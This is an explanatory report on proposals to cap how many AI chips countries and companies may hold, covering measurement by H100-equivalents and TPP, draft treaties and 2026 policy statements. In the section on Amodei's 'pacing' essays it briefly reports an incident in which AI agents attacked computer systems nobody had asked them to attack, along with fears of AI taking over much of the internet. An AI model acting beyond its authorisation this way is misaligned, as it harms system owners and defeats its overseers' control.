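# Limits on national and corporate stockpiles of AI chips

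## What it means to limit AI chip holdings

A holdings cap on AI chips limits the total AI computing hardware that a state or company may have at one time, regardless of how the hardware is used. An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei have competing lines. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but no government caps the total a lawful buyer may hold. So far, holdings caps exist only in draft agreements and proposals, most of them from people who want to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI systems.

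The argument for a cap is that chips are easier to control than AI models or research ideas, which can easily be copied and sent across borders. Chips are physical objects that need buildings and power, inspectors can count them, and very few firms can make them. The main worry is that the same chips also serve ordinary users. A processor that helps train a frontier model this month may run a customer-service chatbot the next, so a cap low enough to constrain training also reduces the capacity available for ordinary services.

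*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which surveys ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes a chip supply chain that depends on a few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins the logic to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, a fast stacked type. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's AI computing capacity, can follow chips to their destinations through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. An authority with access to those plants could track chips much more closely, but the access would help less with chips that left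 the factory years ago, which a holdings cap also covers.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, the process that produces a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. A cap on holdings limits speed but does not directly limit how long the owner runs the chips, so a slow cluster can still complete a very large training run if its owner is willing to wait.

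AI chip holdings are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which has a peak speed of about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a hard limit in FLOP/s. The lower limit is 10^19 FLOP/s, equal to the peak speed of about 10,100 H100s. A site with that many chips draws roughly 10 megawatts.

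To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses speeds for 8-bit numbers, whereas the 990 trillion above is a 16-bit speed. A chip usually handles about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers per second, so the ratio between two chips comes out much the same with either. (US export controls use a different score, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length.) All of these measures rely on rated specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from them.

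### Holdings, production, facilities and training runs

Proposals to restrain AI through its hardware contain several kinds of limit that are easy to confuse. A production limit restricts how many new chips factories make in a year. A facility limit restricts the computing speed at one site or connected cluster. A training-run limit restricts the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model. A holdings cap restricts the total stock of chips a holder has across all its sites, including older chips and idle ones.

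Suppose all four limits are in force. Factories may make 10 million H100-equivalents a year, no site may exceed 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100-equivalents), no training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP, and no company may hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A company owns twenty data centres with 9,000 H100-equivalents in each. It bought the chips over three years from factories that stayed within their quota. It runs translation software for paying customers and has never trained a model. The company complies with the first three limits, but it holds 180,000 H100-equivalents in total and would have to give up 80,000 of them.

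Conversely, a company with 50,000 H100-equivalents in a single building is at half its holdings cap but at nearly five times the facility limit. If its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, it could pass 10^25 FLOP in about six days. A holdings cap is therefore no substitute for a rule on training. But it does limit what an owner could do after deciding to break the other rules. This matters because the translation company would need new software and better connections between sites to turn its chips to training, but no new chips.

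A company can hold far more chips than any single data centre contains. Epoch AI estimated that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents when it was the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A facility limit set at the New Carlisle level would not have restricted any of Google's holdings.

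### Owning, possessing and renting

The word "have" in the definition of a cap can mean own, possess or rent. Owning a chip means holding legal title to it. Possessing it means having physical custody, that is, controlling the building and being able to switch the machine off. Renting it means having the right to run work on it for a time. The owner of a laptop usually also keeps and uses it, but with AI chips these roles often fall to different companies. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

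Ownership can also be complicated. Epoch AI notes that data-centre developers or outside investors share ownership of some of the sites it credits to a technology company, often through a joint venture, and that this will be true of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, which is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a law with penalties would need stricter criteria.

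The distinction matters most for the companies a cap would presumably target. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025, regardless of where it came from.

| Developer | Capacity used, millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
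| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

OpenAI is at the top of the table but owns very few of the chips it uses, so a cap on ownership alone would hardly affect it. A cap on use would cover OpenAI, but it would need a rule to avoid counting the same chip against both OpenAI and Microsoft. National caps have the same problem, because American companies often build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. Whoever drafts a national cap has to decide whether a chip counts against the country where it is located or the country of its owner.

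The table also shows roughly how much a cap could affect ordinary users. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or some 30% of the world total at the time. This is consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of the rest is used to serve cloud customers or to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Google's and Meta's services. Even the 30% includes commercial work, since OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between serving its users and doing research and training. A cap that counts every chip would therefore mostly limit chips doing commercial work, and its supporters have to argue that the option to redirect those chips is dangerous enough to justify limiting them.

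### The stock to be limited

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google's 5 million were roughly a quarter of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's ownership data, give a total of 20.2 million "chips", but this figure is also in H100-equivalents. They attribute 1.12 million of these, or 5.5%, to China, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power. The number of physical chips can be much lower or higher than the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Weaker chips each count as less than one H100-equivalent. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only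 about 10% by computing power, as 何 reports from Epoch's import data, partly because it relies on less powerful chips.

These figures are estimates, based mostly on chip companies' revenue and analysts' reports. According to Epoch AI, the upper end of most of its 90% intervals for chip sales is about twice the lower end. Epoch tracks only the five largest chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Its headline figures for China also omit smuggled chips, and the owners of some chips are unknown. These problems don't undermine the broad picture, but the estimates are too imprecise to enforce a cap.

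The stock has grown a good deal since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites, totaling about 12 million H100-equivalents, made up around 27% of deployed capacity in July 2026. That would put the world total near 44 million, but the 12 million include sites still under construction, so the true figure may well be lower. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) uses chip sales to calculate that computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year. Applying that rate to the 20 million at the end of 2025 gives about 33 million by the middle of 2026. A fair guess for that summer is between 30 and 45 million.

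Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" with the largest data-centre fleets, held around 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The remainder includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national laboratories, and firms that buy chips for their own use. It also includes chips in "sovereign AI" projects supported by governments outside the United States, though companies seem to own most of that hardware. Chinese companies combined owned less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. A corporate cap could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power while applying to only a few companies.

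The imbalance between countries is just as marked, though its size depends on how chips are counted. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. Counting by where chips end up gives a slightly lower ratio. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly seven to one. Counting by owner gives a higher ratio, about thirteen to one between the five hyperscalers alone and all Chinese companies combined. The American lead may still be widening, since the figures 何 cites put the US share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026. On any of these counts, an equal ceiling for both countries would bind the United States long before China.

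The stock is also very young. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but describes them as statistically insignificant and possibly just a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appears in the sales figures. These rates are for new sales, not the total stock. But when sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the total comes to grow at nearly the same rate, and Li's figure of 2.6 is close to 2.5.

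When stocks grow this fast, the timing of a cap matters almost as much as its level. A holder whose stock has grown at the world rate would have to give up about three-fifths of its chips to meet a cap set at its level of a year ago. At the same rate, it would reach a cap of twice its present holdings in about nine months.

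## What the draft agreements and public statements propose

Five proposals published between 2023 and 2025 describe in some detail how governments could restrain AI by controlling its chips. All five are motivated by fear of a catastrophe from AI much more capable than today's. None clearly caps the total stock of chips that a country or company may hold. They limit the size of training runs, the speed of a single AI system, the output of chip factories or the number of chips outside monitored buildings, which would affect total holdings only indirectly.

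### Limits on training runs and AI systems

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete treaty text. Its cap applies to AI systems, not hardware. Countries would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and they would regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. They would also report the amount and location of advanced hardware in large concentrations to international authorities. The text doesn't define "large" and sets no limit on how much hardware a country may hold. Existing chips would stay where they are, and a country that declared ten million of them would comply as long as nobody used them for a system over the limit. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a real treaty would need a conversion rule.

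Miotti and several co-authors later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2025), a longer plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI. Its first phase proposes national laws and institutions that, if implemented correctly, should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. It would also ban processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100-equivalents) and require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 101 H100-equivalents).

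Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether these speed limits apply to a site, a company or a country. If the higher limit applied to everything a company holds, it would cap the company's total stock of chips, and Google would have had to give up 99.8% of its chips at the end of 2025. A company at that limit would have only 10,100 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the separate ban on training runs would hardly matter. The speed limit probably applies to each site, because a company could then link several sites and the training ban would still be needed.

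Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes two limits on computation in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The first limits the total computation that goes into any AI output, including the model's training, to 10^27 FLOP. The second limits an AI system's rate of computation while it runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents. The essay's *Appendixes* define this rate as the computation used to produce the system's next output, divided by the time between outputs. For an ordinary model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

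The limit therefore applies to each AI system rather than to its owner. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents could comply by running fifty systems on about 100,000 each. But the systems would have to be separate, because Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed an output. Models that pass work to one another would count as a single system, even if their chips were in different countries.

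Aguirre's lower threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s or about 1,010 H100-equivalents, applies to chips joined by fast connections. Chips in a cluster that powerful would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running, and the cluster's operator would report how much computation the chips had done. He would begin with software and firmware updates to existing chips and rely on new chip designs later. Owners would not have to give up any hardware. Aguirre concedes that as chips get faster, a fixed threshold will cover clusters of fewer and fewer chips, and eventually single chips.

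A 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button" would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. It is one of only two proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that would cap chip production, and it includes export controls as well. A production cap comes closer to limiting total stocks, but the world's stock would still grow under any quota larger than the number of chips retired each year. A quota alone would not stop one company from buying most of the new chips. The proposal would also limit the connections between chips and require firmware that needs a current licence, but it does not include a register of where chips are.

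The most detailed rules for existing chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

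Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only these four give thresholds. Their comparison does not include Miotti's 2023 treaty. The table also shows the speed thresholds in H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Training licensed, reported or monitored above | Speed ban above | Speed that triggers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
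| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100-equivalents), probably per site | 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100-equivalents), probably per site |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100-equivalents), per AI system | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100-equivalents), per connected cluster |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents, per cluster |

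The compute limits in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, which some openly available models had already passed. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. Their agreement would let people keep using such models but not train new ones with that much compute. Miotti's 2023 treaty has the same limit but also covers possession and use, so on a plain reading it would require countries to withdraw those models.

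### How the MIRI draft would treat existing chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a version of the MIRI treaty with notes on each article. It has the same training limits and the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A new international agency, the ISIA, would carry out inspections under a council of 15 countries. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

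The rules start by defining a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 and fall outside the definition, but three in one building are covered, as is a single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia machine that fills one rack.

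The number 16 comes from the training limits. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary on these rules calculates that a small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A looser training ban would justify a higher chip limit. With a ban at 10^25 FLOP, for example, the same two years would allow 160 H100s. The drafters also wanted to spare hobbyists, and very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. They also doubted that inspectors could enforce a much lower limit.

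Each country would have to find all its covered clusters and submit a register of them within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days.

They would have the same 120 days to bring all these clusters into facilities declared to the agency. A large data centre could itself become a declared facility, and its chips would stay in place and in private ownership. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data centre, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The drafters expect authorities to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but they concede that moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need to build more space. The 120-day deadline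 looks optimistic for small owners. The commentary describes a staged alternative: sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules in the first 10 days, sites above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. That would suit the inspectors' capacity better, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

The small clusters would be harder to find than to move. According to the draft, intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the draft's threshold. Below that size, the draft relies on governments to search their own territory under the agency's supervision. Governments could examine sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their clusters. If the agency suspected a hidden site, its council could order an inspection by majority vote,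 and the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections per country per year.

Countries would have to notify the agency at least 14 days before any transfer of registered chips, at home or abroad, and the transfer could go ahead only if the agency had the chance to observe it. In an emergency, they could move chips first and report as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the agency certified their destruction, and owners could not destroy them unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. Without this rule, an owner could report chips as scrapped and send them to a secret site.

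Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. They could also rerun one of the operator's declared tasks at an agency facility to see whether the results match. If these methods could not give enough assurance that the chips were not doing banned work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

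In practice, the switch-off rule could be harsher than many holdings caps. The commentary describes current chips' security features as limited and estimates that robust ones would take another two to five years to develop. If inspectors could not compensate by other means, the agency might have to shut down a large share of the world's AI capacity, even though owners would keep all their chips. But a shutdown is much easier to reverse than destruction, because a government that expelled the inspectors could turn the chips back on.

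### Where the MIRI draft comes closest to a cap

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents limits the size of an unmonitored cluster, not the total that one owner may have. A company with a thousand offices could in principle keep 15 H100-equivalents in each, or 15,000 outside the monitored sites. It could not link them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, use them for banned training, or create the arrangement by splitting up a larger cluster. The draft sets no limit on how many chips anyone may keep in monitored sites.

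*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page for readers of the book, describes something closer to a limit on ownership. It acknowledges that the book's position would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. This limit is half the treaty's figure and applies to a person rather than a cluster, but like the treaty's, it covers only unmonitored chips.

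The draft is strictest towards countries that refuse to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The agency would normally approve sales of chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. This effectively limits what non-members can hold, although the draft presents it as a condition of membership and gives no number. The council could also order a member that broke the treaty to give up chips.

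Chip production could continue under the treaty. The version on the book's website sets no production quota, although Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a production cap to Scher and colleagues. It halts production only at factories that the agency cannot track. It also restricts or bans research on faster chips and better manufacturing methods. The number of chips in the world could therefore keep growing, while the speed of each new chip might stay roughly where it was when the treaty began.

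To enforce a cap on holdings, an authority would need a register of chips, notice of transfers and proof of destruction, all of which the MIRI draft provides for. A cap would add a maximum for each holder and a rule for chips held above it.

### Why its authors leave the stock in place

Scher and colleagues considered whether letting existing chips survive is too risky. They acknowledge that a country with a large stock could break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still chose the more permissive rule because they wanted a treaty that governments might sign and that would let people keep using existing AI models. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would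 be enough.

A supporter of holdings caps would mainly dispute that optimism. Monitoring can reveal that a country has started a banned training run, but somebody then has to act on the information. A smaller stock of chips would give other countries more time to act, even if they reacted slowly. But the harm to ordinary services would make governments less willing to sign a treaty with such a cap.

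Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips, even though the stock is growing so fast that new chips will soon far outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster big enough to train a dangerous model is just as dangerous however many chips the rest of the world buys. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

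Aguirre believes that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of remote control, and he would use software updates to turn many of them on. Scher and colleagues disagree, pointing out that an owner could decline to install the update. Aguirre's plan relies on legal penalties and the cooperation of a few large companies, which may well be enough to make a company comply if it wants to stay in business. The plan seems much weaker against a government that wants to cheat, and physical access to the chips looks necessary in that case.

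The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken any limit expressed in chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, 16 H100s could do after one year what takes 48 today, so a limit of 16 would have to fall to about five to have the same effect. After three years it would have to be below a single H100. A cap on holdings would weaken in the same way unless it were lowered regularly or research were slowed.

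### What companies and governments supported in 2026

No government or leading AI company adopted a cap on chip holdings in the political initiatives of autumn 2026. The debate was mostly about the speed of AI development and letting outsiders check what developers do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

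Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Pacing would mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei was explicit that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. An agreement among rivals to limit their chip purchases would presumably fall into this category.

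His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and impose a general duty to pace development. The speed limits apply to how fast AI improves rather than to the FLOP/s of anyone's chips. Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argued that the United States should keep its export controls while seeking safety cooperation with China. Those controls are the only part of his outline aimed directly at chips, and they do not cap what American companies can hold. A cap low enough to slow the leading developers would also restrict Amodei's company, Anthropic.

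Amodei, like Scher and colleagues at MIRI, wants more time for safety research and does not think an American halt would work on its own. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, while Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They disagree about how much time is needed and whether China would join. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, whereas Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt for decades. A holdings cap might appeal to someone between these positions, who wants a lasting way to slow AI development without banning large training runs. But Amodei's outline relies on evaluators and on rules for developers, and a developer could follow all of those rules while doubling its stock of chips.

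The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, had taken only small steps. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would help the two countries explain an accident to each other, but it does not require either to declare its chips. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump the same month, is voluntary. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Nvidia and large users of its chips, such as Meta.

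In "We need to draw a line in the sand" (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The plan does not propose declarations of large chip stocks, though a duty to disclose risks could perhaps be extended to include them.

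## Units of measurement: chip counts and aggregate performance

The simplest cap would limit the number of chips. Inspectors can count chips, read their serial numbers and compare both with sales records, without anyone having to agree on how fast each chip is. But a count treats every chip as equal, so an owner at the limit has a reason to replace old chips with the fastest ones on sale. A company that swapped 100,000 Nvidia H100s for the same number of newer B200s would more than double its computing speed without changing its count. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Google TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped therefore became about 20% faster in three months.

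It isn't always clear what counts as one chip. A B200 joins two large dies (pieces of silicon that carry circuits) in one package, and Cerebras sells a processor as big as a whole silicon wafer. A cap on the number of chips would encourage designers to put more into each package.

A cap on summed performance removes the incentive to swap slower chips for faster ones, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Inspectors would still count chips, but they would also identify each model, look up its score in an agreed list and add up the scores. US export rules already require licence applicants to report the total score of the AI chips they want to ship, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Identifying the model can be difficult. Nvidia makes the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, from the same basic silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry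 disabled. Inspectors would need part numbers or a speed test to tell the two apart.

### The TPP formula

The obvious candidate for the score is total processing performance (TPP). The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of their scores.

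The H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second amount to 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It uses this figure to define an H100-equivalent. (The number 15,840 appears twice in the draft, which can confuse readers. It is the TPP of one H100 and also the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second, because the formula multiplies by 16 bits and the treaty's threshold is 16 chips.)

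A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents equals 1.584 billion TPP. The table applies this cap to three Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's advertised speeds and memory figures. *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token* (Hart, 2026) also lists the B200's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory.

| | H100 | B200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 990 | 2,250 | 148 |
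| TPP | 15,840 | 36,000 | 2,368 |
| Memory per chip, GB | 80 | 180 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip, TB/s | 3.35 | 8 | 4 |
| Chips allowed under the cap | 100,000 | 44,000 | 669,000 |
| Memory of the whole fleet, million GB | 8.0 | 7.9 | 64 |
| Bandwidth of the whole fleet, TB/s | 335,000 | 352,000 | 2,676,000 |

The H100 and B200 fleets are nearly equal on every total. The H20 fleet has the same TPP but eight times the memory and bandwidth.

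Real fleets would mix chip types. Suppose a company owns 60,000 H100s, 10,000 B200s and 100,000 H20s. Their scores are 950 million, 360 million and 237 million TPP, which add up to 1.547 billion, or about 97,700 H100-equivalents, so the company's 170,000 chips fall just under the cap. The H20s make up 15% of its score but 59% of its bandwidth, and its total bandwidth of 681,000 TB/s is twice that of a fleet of 100,000 H100s. The company could get still more bandwidth by trading its H100s for about 400,000 H20s, and it would stay under the cap.

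### Why bandwidth matters for running models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 GB. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read that much data, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token, about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time.

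The H20 reads the same model in 17.5 milliseconds and can generate 57 tokens a second. It is faster than the H100 at this task, even though its TPP is only 15% as high.

Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, since the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. In this example, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users and the H100's at about 300. But the chip must also keep each conversation's context in memory and reread it for every token. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 GB left for contexts and the H20 has 26 GB. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, build up especially long contexts. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how such conversations fill the fast memory and force operators to move some data to slower memory or disks. Operators also spread large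 models over many chips, so this example is only a rough guide to a real service.

Training depends more on arithmetic, because the developer can process a large batch of text each time the chips read the parameters. The H20 fleet would have no advantage in training, and the need to coordinate 669,000 chips would probably reduce its performance. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, falls in between because the model first has to generate the attempts.

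To use this loophole, the owner would have to buy nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s, and at their rated power the H20s alone would draw about 268 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s. Few companies would choose such a fleet if they could freely buy B200s. But under a tight cap, the H20's extra cost might be worth paying, and a chip company could design an even more lopsided chip.

### Other things a TPP total misses

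Chips work faster on shorter numbers. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the B200 scores 36,000 in all three formats. This makes TPP hard to manipulate by choosing a convenient number format, but the score does not reflect the speed an owner can gain by doing the same work with shorter numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it reaches at most about 1,980 trillion operations per second. If 4-bit numbers are good enough for the task, the 44,000 B200s allowed under the cap can match 200,000 H100s.

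This creates a mismatch in the MIRI draft. Its training limits count every operation in full, even at low precision, while its limit on unmonitored chips uses TPP. Seven B200s have slightly less TPP than the sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored. But at half of peak speed, the B200s could use 4-bit numbers to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about one year, while the H100s would take about two.

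Sparsity is easier to deal with. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero if an AI model's parameters follow a certain pattern, and datasheets often list the doubled speed this allows. An H100 would score nearly 31,700 at that speed. The MIRI draft specifies non-sparse speed. Without such a rule, one party could declare half the score that another declared for the same type of chip.

TPP does not measure the connections between chips, which have a large effect on performance. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from an investment firm, cites SemiAnalysis measurements of B200s running the DeepSeek R1 model. Each B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that joined 72 of them with fast links. An owner could therefore fill its allowance with chips and then quadruple their output by buying better racks. One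 remedy is to require owners to declare the links along with the chips, as the MIRI draft does in its register.

Software can matter even more. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on one model between February and May 2026, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program for running models. A hardware score wouldn't reflect this gain. A cap based on measured output would, but then a software update could push a company over the limit even if it bought nothing. An owner could also easily fake a low score by running its chips badly on the day of the test, since well-tuned jobs use perhaps 35–50% of a chip's rated speed and poorly tuned ones as little as 10–20%. Theoretical peak speed is a crude measure, but the owner can't change it.

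Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and their communication with one another as well as by FLOP/s. Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

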